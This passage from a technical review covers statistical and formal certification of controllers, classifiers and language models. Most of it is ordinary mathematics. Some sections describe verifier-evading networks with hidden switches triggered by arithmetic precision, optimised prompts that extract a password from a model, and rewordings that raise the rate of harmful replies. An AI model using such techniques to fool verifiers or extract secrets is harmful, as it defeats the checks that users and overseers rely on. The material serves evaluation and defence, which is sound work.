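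Other writers have attributed to Littlewood and Strigini a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this in 2011, arguing that the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

### Bayesian claims and their priors

Littlewood and Strigini call the classical meaning of confidence "contrived" because it refers to experiments that nobody carried out. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which gives the unknown failure probability p a distribution. The prior expresses what an assessor believes before the test, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results to give the posterior. The assessor can then state the probability that p is below a bound, given the observed sample. Many readers wrongly take 1−β to be this probability.

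They would be nearly right under a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in N rollouts, the posterior probability that p exceeds ε is then B(k; N+1, ε), almost exactly the expression in the binomial bound. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this prior as common in safety work, where it gives the estimate (k+1)/(N+2) for p.

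But a uniform prior is a strange belief about a well-designed system. It implies that half of all runs are expected to fail and that p has only one chance in 10,000 of being below 10⁻⁴. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses Jeffreys' prior, which some researchers use for driverless cars and which puts more weight near zero than a uniform prior does. For a constant failure rate, reaching 95% probability that the rate is below λ takes 3.0/λ hours without a failure under a uniform prior and 1.9/λ hours under Jeffreys' prior. Choosing Jeffreys' prior therefore shortens the test by more than a third without any new evidence.

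A flat prior does not solve the problem of demonstrating ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that under this prior, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀+t) of running another t hours without failure. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore only 50%, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

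Stronger priors can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. One prior that gives an even chance after the test already gives a 45.8% chance before it. The thousand hours without failure add about four percentage points.

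The prior then needs to be justified. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods can sometimes give enough confidence from limited data, but only if the prior accurately represents what the assessor knows. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) reduce the risk of overstating that knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives only the probabilities that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that p is below some level, and the method finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those probabilities would give.

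This offers a way to combine a proof with a test. Suppose an engineer has a proof that F is empty but allows for a mistake in it, and gives the conclusion a probability θ of being true. Nothing else is known about p. For a large number N of clean rollouts, Salako and Muhammad's formula implies that the next N starts will all be safe with probability at least

2√θ / (1 + √θ)

| Prior probability θ that F is empty | Worst case before the test | Worst case after N clean rollouts |
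|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9975 |

In the last three rows, the worst prior puts the remaining probability on a failure mass of between 0.7/N and 0.9/N. The test has a 40 to 50% chance of missing a region of that size, which is still large enough to cause a failure later. Clean rollouts give no assurance to an engineer who starts with θ = 0, but they can cut the worst-case chance of failure from 10% to 2.6% for one who starts with 90% confidence in the proof.

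A high θ needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If we start out ignorant of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). By that formula, a track record alone would justify θ = 0.99 only after 98 earlier proofs had all been correct. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

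A conservative confidence level is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so an assessor must repeat the calculation for each. They also report that small departures from independence between runs can change the result considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case. If the prior evidence is weak and the runs may be correlated, a long series of successes can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence, because strong correlation could explain the series as well as reliability could. This problem does not arise when a deterministic system is run from independently drawn states, but it may arise when the runs are consecutive hours of driving or flight.

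## Does the certificate describe the states and the system met in use?

Lin and Bansal's figure of 99.974% applies to starting states that a tester draws at random from the three-vehicle set and runs in a simulator. In use, routes and traffic determine where the vehicles start, and real vehicles don't follow the simulator's equations exactly. A deterministic certificate needs no sampling distribution, but it also describes a model rather than the real vehicles.

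### The density-ratio rule

Lin and Bansal let the tester choose any sampling distribution P over S, but the resulting violation level ε holds only for that choice. To transfer it to the operating distribution P′, engineers need to compare the two densities, p and p′. Suppose p′(x) ≤ κ p(x) at every state in S. Then

P′(F) = ∫_F p′(x) dx ≤ κ ∫_F p(x) dx = κ P(F) ≤ κε

The confidence stays at 1−β because this step involves no more sampling. The inequality only has to hold inside F, but engineers have to check it over all of S because nobody knows where F is. The same argument applies in importance sampling when the weights are capped.

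Suppose the tester samples uniformly from a nine-dimensional box, but the system starts only in the middle half of each axis. The operating region then has 1/2⁹ of the volume, so κ = 512, and a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ guarantees only that at most 5.1% of starts fail. If the system uses 90% of each axis, κ is 2.6. If it uses a third of each axis, κ is 19,683 and the bound exceeds 1.

The failure rate reaches 5.1% only if all of F lies inside the operating region. If F is spread evenly over the box, the rate stays at 10⁻⁴, but the certificate doesn't show which case holds. Certifying 10⁻⁴ inside the operating region at β = 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 189 million clean rollouts from the whole box, or 368,396 from the region itself. A tester who knows where the system will start should therefore sample from that region.

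κ can also be close to 1. Dietrich and colleagues drew their quadrotor's starting states from a normal distribution cut off at the sides of a box, which is so narrow that the density is almost flat. If the quadrotor instead started uniformly in the box, κ would be about 1.27, and the certified bound would rise from 0.0138 to 0.0175.

### Opponents and controllers that seek out the edge

For some uses of a safe set, κ has no bound. In a safety filter, an ordinary controller runs until the learned value falls to the cut-off, and the certified controller then takes over. Every takeover happens at the edge of S, which has zero volume, so no multiple of a uniform density can bound the distribution of takeover states.

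Failures also tend to cluster near the edge of the safe set, as they did in Dietrich and colleagues' cruise-control test. A driver who waited until the last moment the set allowed to brake would usually do so inside the failure region.

An opponent who can choose the starting state will pick one in F every time, so the failure probability is 1 for any nonempty F, however small ε is.

Changing the controller can also change the operating distribution. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that affect the distribution of the uncertain quantity they are meant to handle. If engineers certify a new controller using states collected under an old one, the bound holds for the states the old controller produced, but the system may visit different states once the new one is in use.

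### Bounds that allow for a shift

Distributionally robust certificates hold for every operating distribution within a stated distance of the sampling distribution. They differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between P and P′ is at most ρ, then P′(F) ≤ ε + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for conformal prediction. The rule helps if, for example, one start in a hundred is from a fixed parking position and the rest follow P. No finite κ exists in that case, but the failure probability is at most ε + 0.01. In the nine-dimensional example, ρ is 511/512, so the rule gives no useful bound.

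Real shifts can be too large for this kind of correction. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested a robust form of conformal prediction that aimed for 90% coverage and could therefore tolerate only shifts with a total variation of less than 0.1. The measured shift was larger in every case study, even for data meant to match the calibration conditions. Coverage fell short of 90% in nearly all cases.

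The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use it to bound the risk when engineers design a device with simulated data and then use it in the real world. If the distance is at most μ, each state drawn from P′ can be paired with one drawn from P so that the average gap is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, a gap exceeds R with probability at most μ/R. So

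P′(F) ≤ P(some state within R of x fails) + μ/R

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply this result to forward reachable sets. They fit balls, ellipsoids or similar shapes around recorded trajectories with a margin of R, and a penalty term lets the fit leave out a few outliers.

Checking a safe set this way is harder, because a rollout tests one starting state and not the ball around it. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin J solves this. If J(x) > m, every state in S within m/L of x is safe, and setting R = m/L gives

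P′(F) ≤ P(J(x) ≤ m) + μL/m

The tester counts every run with a margin of m or less as a failure and applies the usual binomial bound. The number of rollouts doesn't grow with the dimension, because the balls don't have to cover S. But with L = 1 and m = 0.1, a shift of μ = 0.001 adds 0.01 to the bound, which is 100 times ε when ε = 10⁻⁴.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, bound the average cost of a run instead of the failure probability. A shift measured in Wasserstein distance raises the bound by L times its size, where L measures how strongly the cost depends on the disturbances. For linear systems, they bound L from the controller's equations, so an engineer can choose a controller that is less sensitive to the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) measures the shift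 with f-divergences instead, and predicts during a run whether the system will meet its requirements. All these methods need a limit on the size of the shift, and samples from P alone can't provide one.

### Disturbances that the rollouts did not contain

A rollout tests only the disturbances that occur in it. Hamilton–Jacobi theory can allow for the worst disturbance within stated limits, but Lin and Bansal's three-vehicle problem has no disturbances, so their certificate doesn't cover wind or a faulty steering motor.

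Testers can draw a random disturbance along with each starting state, but the measured failure rate is still an average over disturbances. Suppose gusts push a vehicle left or right at each of 20 steps, and from every starting state exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences causes a crash. With random gusts, about one run in a million fails, but an opponent who controlled the gusts could cause a crash from every starting state.

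Rollouts against a simulated opponent test the controller only against that opponent. Givens and colleagues' aircraft controller, for example, collided more than three times as often against a learned pursuer as against a simple one.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* gives separate guarantees for worst-case and sampled disturbances. The system stays safe with probability 1 if it starts inside the robust invariant set, and with probability at least (1−ε)^K if it starts from a certified state outside that set. ε bounds the chance that a disturbance breaks the certificate's condition in one step, and K is the maximum number of steps the system can need to reach the invariant set. With ε = 0.01 and K = 20, this lower bound is about 82%.

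### Local certificates in a drone race

Another approach is to certify a small region near the current state while the system runs. Smith and colleagues tried this in a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. One drone has to overtake another and fly through a narrow gate without hitting it or entering the other drone's downwash.

Before the race, the method draws 158 random states and runs the learned controller from each. It also replays the same commands from a second state nearby and records the largest distance between the two runs at each time step. A state belongs to the global set if its own simulated run would still succeed after allowing for deviations of that size. Until the drone reaches its target region, the method then chooses a controller at every step:

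1. If the drone is in the global set, the learned controller flies.
2. If not, the method finds the nearest point on the global set's boundary, draws 158 states from a ball around that point and runs a rollout from each. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and draws again. Once all 158 succeed, the learned controller flies if the drone is inside the ball.
3. Otherwise, a model-based planner steers towards the nearest certified region.

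Across 500 random starts, this combination had a higher success rate than the learned controller alone, the planner alone and several controllers with other safety methods. In a timing test of 1,423 steps, the local sampling ran in 47% of steps and the fallback planner in 38%. The system therefore seems to have used the learned controller because of a local certificate in only about 9% of steps. An average step took 126 milliseconds on a workstation, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

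The settings were ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, so a local certificate allows up to a tenth of the ball to fail. It applies to a state drawn uniformly from the ball, but the drone is in the particular state the race has led to. Smith and colleagues say their bounds don't refer to the distribution of states during flight. With a deterministic simulator, a single rollout from the current state would be more informative. The ball is more useful when the drone's position is known only approximately, but the samples should then follow the distribution of the position error. The simulation also assumes that the opponent flies by a fixed rule, so the certificate doesn't cover an opponent that behaves differently.

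Smith and colleagues leave certifying the repeated shrinking to later work. This gap is easy to close. If a tenth of the states in a ball fail, the ball would pass 158 rollouts with a probability of only 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even with a thousand attempts the chance of a false certificate would be below 10⁻⁴.

The global certificate has a more serious problem. The proof bounds the deviation at each time step separately, but the certificate depends on all the bounds holding at once. If the 30 bounds for a 30-step run are treated as the decisions in one scenario problem, 158 samples support an ε of about 0.3, not 0.1.

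### What a proof assumes about the system

If F is empty, P′(F) is zero for every operating distribution, so a proof that F is empty makes κ irrelevant. But the proof applies only to the model. Samari and colleagues note that accurate models are often unavailable, and that available ones tend to be incomplete or too complex to use. It is also hard to quantify the mismatch between a model fitted to data and the real system.

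A proof can allow for a mismatch if someone can bound it. Suppose the real system's rate of motion differs from the model's by at most δ, and the gradient of the learned value Ṽ is never longer than G. Along a real run, Ṽ can then fall faster than in the model by at most Gδ per unit of time. In CARe, the states with Ṽ(x, 0) > E are safe in the model, so those with

Ṽ(x, 0) > E + GδT

are safe in reality, as long as the runs stay inside the domain that the solver checked. A larger mismatch shrinks the certified set, and one that exceeds the assumed δ invalidates the proof. Dietrich and colleagues' cruise-control set, for example, came from a formula that assumed hard braking, and it contained failing states once the car braked only as hard as is typical on a motorway.

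Sensing errors can invalidate a proof in the same way. The three-vehicle controller switches between full left and full right turns, and near the switch a tiny error in a measured heading can reverse the turn. A proof that assumes exact measurements doesn't cover the resulting run.

### Verified networks that broke their verified property

Even if the physical model is perfect, the software may not compute what the proof describes. Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found classifiers of small images that violated a property proved by MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. The property was that no image within a set distance of a given one would get a different label.

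They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property, and found the nearby image that came closest to getting a different label. They then made random changes of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, until rounding errors changed the label. They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the same network, and the label changed in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast convolution method accounted for 32 of the 82.

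These images were deliberately close to the limit of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for violations around ordinary test images instead, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. Murray searched three normally trained networks and found no violations at the usual distances.

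Murray then changed one network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel out, but in floating point they made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

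Someone who controls the weights can do more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or order of the additions. The order matters because, in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. One network had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time on a graphics card, and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. None of the verifiers they tested detected all the switches.

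### What verifiers have done since

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has changed how it checks counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance. But with a tolerance, two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

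Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers rerun each counterexample with fixed software versions, and its input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software computes the network. The rules also leave false proofs undetected unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

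Murray solves this by computing how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the certified distance and requiring that much extra margin. The new certifier rejected all the known false certificates and takes milliseconds per input. It loses few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, a set of colour images, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the lost certificates. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

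Another option is to verify the network's program code with its floating-point operations included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. The tool with the most correct answers got 375 right, but it also reported 69 violations that didn't exist. Szász and colleagues expect that verification will require the exact precision and order of operations on the machine that runs the network.

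For safe sets, rounding is probably a smaller problem than errors in the physical model, unless someone has tampered with the network. CARe's best error bound was 0.243, so raising the cut-off by another 10⁻⁵ to allow for rounding would hardly change the set, though someone would still have to show that 10⁻⁵ is enough.

### Testing the simulator or the machine

Simulated sampling shares many of these weaknesses. If the cruise-control set is correct for the hard braking its formula assumed, a simulator that assumes the same braking will find no failures, no matter how many rollouts are run. The table compares how each kind of evidence deals with the main sources of error.

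| Source of error | Proof from a model | Simulated rollouts | Rollouts on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong equations of motion | covered only up to a stated limit | not detected | included |
| Sensing errors | covered only if modelled | covered only if simulated | included |
| Rounding | covered only if bounded | included if the software and hardware match | included |
| Change in starting states | no effect within S | multiplies ε by up to κ | multiplies ε by up to κ |
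| Worst-case disturbance | covered within stated limits | usually missed | usually missed |

Testing real vehicles avoids the most model error, but it is slow. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05 takes 29,956 runs without a failure, or 104 days of continuous testing at five minutes each. The tester has to put the vehicles into random starting states, and every failure is a real crash. The result also applies only to the vehicles and conditions tested, so a software update or a change of season may invalidate it.

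Adding simulated runs doesn't by itself reduce the number of real ones. A real run can fail either where the simulated run also fails or where it succeeds, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation succeeds)

Only real runs can measure the last term, and bounding it by 10⁻⁴ takes the same 29,956 clean runs. Engineers can use fewer real runs only if they assume something about the mismatch, for example that the real and simulated margins never differ by more than Δ. Under that assumption, they can count every simulated run with a margin of Δ or less as a failure, and the binomial bound then applies to the real system.

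A proof that allows for a mismatch of δ needs the same kind of assumption, but a simulator can be more realistic than the model used in the proof. Dietrich and colleagues note that computing a safe set is generally intractable for a detailed model, so they take a candidate set from a simple model and test it on a detailed one. A proof may therefore have to allow for a larger mismatch than a simulated test does, although it covers every state and disturbance within its limits.

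## Sampled and proved safety claims for neural classifiers and language models

Engineers also certify neural networks that label images or answer questions. For these networks, the "state" is the input, a single run of the network replaces the rollout, and a failure is a wrong label or a harmful reply.

Choosing a sampling distribution is much harder for images and text. A uniform draw from a box of positions and headings gives a plausible traffic situation, but a uniform draw from all possible images is almost always random noise, and one from all possible texts is gibberish. Evaluators therefore have to sample from a collection of photographs or prompts, and there is no agreed one. Users also choose their own inputs, and some look for ones that make the system fail. If a user keeps sending one failing prompt, the density ratio κ between use and testing is so large that a PAC bound is useless.

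### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no assumption about how inputs are distributed, because it certifies one image at a time against every small change to that image. It replaces the original network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the label the network is most likely to output after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

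Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance D. The noisy copies then follow a shifted Gaussian. The shift does the most damage if the network gives the winning label to exactly those images on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case, p falls to

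Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so it can't change within the radius

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

*Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The argument holds for any network because the added noise ensures that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance (a known Lipschitz constant).

The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from N noisy copies. If all N votes agree, the zero-failure rule gives p ≥ β^(1/N) with confidence 1−β, so the largest radius that any test can certify is

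r_max = σ Φ⁻¹(β^(1/N))

At β = 0.001 this gives:

| Noisy copies N | Largest certifiable radius |
|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1.83σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Doubling the radius from 3.81σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. Raising σ is an easier way to increase the radius, but more noise hides more of the image. Evaluators measure this trade-off with certified accuracy, which *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) computes as the share of test images that get the right label and have a certified radius of at least r.

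*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation by passing the noise through a locally linear version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its comparison table also shows that certified accuracy depends heavily on training the network on noisy images. With that training, an earlier method using uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, where distance is the total change over all pixels. Without it, the figure was about 10% at either radius, the same as guessing among ten classes.

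Certified accuracy can be well below accuracy measured under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness against actual attacks up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, and attributes the gap to a conservative bound computed from only 200 noisy copies of each input. The gap is also partly due to how robustness was measured. The attack figure excludes inputs that the classifier already got wrong, and the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have succeeded more often.

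With smoothing, an evaluator can use a random sample of noisy copies of an image to state, with confidence 1−β, that no change to the image smaller than r alters the smoothed classifier's label. The claim covers every such change, including those an attacker would choose, although the evidence is only a sample. The evaluator doesn't have to find small failure regions because smoothing makes them harmless. If one noisy copy in a million gets the wrong label, the result of the vote over the copies stays the same.

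The guarantee applies only if the deployed system classifies by vote, because the original network may still fail inside the certified ball. The label can stay the same throughout the ball and still be wrong. Each new image needs its own certificate, which has its own chance of error, so certifying 10,000 images at β = 0.001 could produce ten false certificates on average.

### Global robustness by sampling

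An evaluator may want one statement about a whole classifier instead of one per image. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw N images from the data distribution. For each image, they compute the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the label it chose, and use a separate tool to find the distance to the nearest image with a different label.

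An image is a counterexample to the pair (r, s) if its score is at least s but a differently labelled image lies within distance r of it. The counterexamples to any pair fill a corner region on a plot of distance against score. A large enough random sample will, with high confidence, include an image from every such corner that has a probability mass of at least ε. The required sample size N depends on the simple shape of these corners, not on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

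The result is a conditional guarantee. Let p_min be a lower limit on the share of images that score at least s. With confidence 1−β, for every pair without a counterexample in the sample,

P(a differently labelled image lies within r, given a score of at least s) < ε/p_min

With ε = 10⁻⁴, p_min = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1% and the method needs 989,534 images. For a single pair fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule supports the same 1% claim after local checks on 459 high-scoring images. The extra samples let the evaluator choose any pair after seeing the data.

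The meaning of the guarantee depends on the tool that measures distance. For their largest sample, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient-based attack. On a network with 9.5 million parameters, this took 39 minutes when the network had ordinary training and about five hours when it had been trained against attacks. An attack can miss the nearest differently labelled image, so the certificate covers only what that attack can find. They also used a verifier that proves a lower bound on the distance. On a network with 1.7 million parameters, it took about four hours for 31,635 images and supported a 5% bound.

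In 211 of 230 runs, the guarantee was consistent with 10,000 unseen test images. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding noise to a limited set of images, and they suggest that the resulting mismatch in distributions explains many of the other 19 runs. They prove that if the total variation distance between the sampling and operating distributions is at most Λ, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). At the settings above, Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and the bound fails completely once Λ reaches 0.01.

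An evaluator can therefore use the certificate to state how many high-scoring images are easy to attack, if the images in use resemble the test images. An attacker who can choose both the starting image and the change can pick an image from the remaining 1%.

A deployed network may also differ from the tested one, because compilers reorder its arithmetic to make it faster. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how often the two versions give different labels. Their test accepts if the disagreement rate is at most θ, rejects if the rate exceeds θ by more than a set margin, and otherwise reports insufficient evidence. At θ = 10⁻³ it accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected four and left 19 undecided. Since the compiled network can fail only where the original fails or the two disagree, an evaluator can add θ to a bound on the original's failure rate if both refer to the same distribution.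 Li and colleagues sampled small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, so the failure bound must use the same distribution over those neighbourhoods.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models usually choose each word at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply a thousand times can still get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without tricks to get around their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next word, and the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random replies.

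| Model | Likeliest words | At least one in 10,000 replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of replies they had to generate. Their proposal distribution mixed each original model with an unsafe version, made by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would need.

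The estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewording. Their comparison runs of 10,000 replies are too small to check the first figure, but they confirmed by plain sampling that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

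An evaluator with access to a model's weights can estimate how often the model answers a given prompt harmfully, as judged by another model that can make mistakes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. As in splitting, they repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies where the model's internal activations suggest that a failure is near.

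The other question is how often a random prompt causes a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines this problem for a model that always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one). The evaluator wants the probability that a random prompt makes the model pick a particular token. Plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero for very rare tokens, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

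Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several estimators on tiny models with one, two or four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 2³² random prompts for each prompt distribution, which would produce the rarest tokens only about four times. The methods failed in different ways:

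- Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero.
- Wu and Hilton's other method splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This avoids zeros but overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens.
- Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Its estimates were closer to the true values on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution of activations had the wrong tails.

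Splitting did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that overestimates did better when underestimates counted much more. A safety evaluator might therefore prefer the second method, but its upward bias is not a certified upper bound, and it is not guaranteed to overestimate on another model.

Failures can also cluster on a few inputs, so they are worth searching for. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports that language models' errors on maths problems were spread evenly across the names used in the question but concentrated at a few values of certain numbers.

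### Extrapolating to prompts that the test did not contain

A company may test a thousand prompts and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong. For each test prompt, they compute the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

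ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. A straight line means it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have p of about 0.002 and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.02.

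Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any useful answer takes many samples per prompt. The smaller and larger sets of prompts also came from the same distribution.

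The forecast did much worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

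Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast error has three main sources. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true tail is curved, the straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed, the forecast can be far too low.

They built the third case into a game in which a model must not reveal a password. An algorithm had optimised 0.32% of the prompts to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The same limit applies to failure regions in a safe set. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecaster that uses only common prompts can succeed.

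To fix this, they fine-tuned the model to make the forecast accurate, which reduced the average squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But they tested only the kinds of prompts included in the training, so the result doesn't show that a forecast would be accurate for a new kind of attack.

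Extrapolation lets an evaluator make statements about deployments much larger than the test, which a PAC certificate can do only with a bound that grows with the number of prompts. But these statements depend on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed. Some researchers prefer to report only what they counted. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits a curve to the severity of language models' errors but warns that the fit is not a calibrated tool for extrapolation. It estimates about 3,000 to 63,000 severe errors per million queries in deployment, depending on the model, by scaling up counts from about 4,000 test questions.

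### Proofs for guardrail classifiers

Many companies protect a language model with a guardrail classifier, a second network that blocks text it scores as harmful. Proving that the guardrail catches every harmful prompt would avoid having to guess which prompts users will send, but "harmful prompt" has no mathematical definition. Changing one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, so prompts within a small ball may not share a meaning, whereas images within a small ball usually show the same thing.

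Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, therefore define harm inside the network. A guardrail first turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its last hidden state. The classification head then multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through the network and drew a box around their hidden states. If coordinate i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest total anywhere in it is

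z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

The squeezing function increases with its input, so if z_min gives a score above the blocking threshold, every other point in the box does too. The check takes one pass through the weights, even for a large model.

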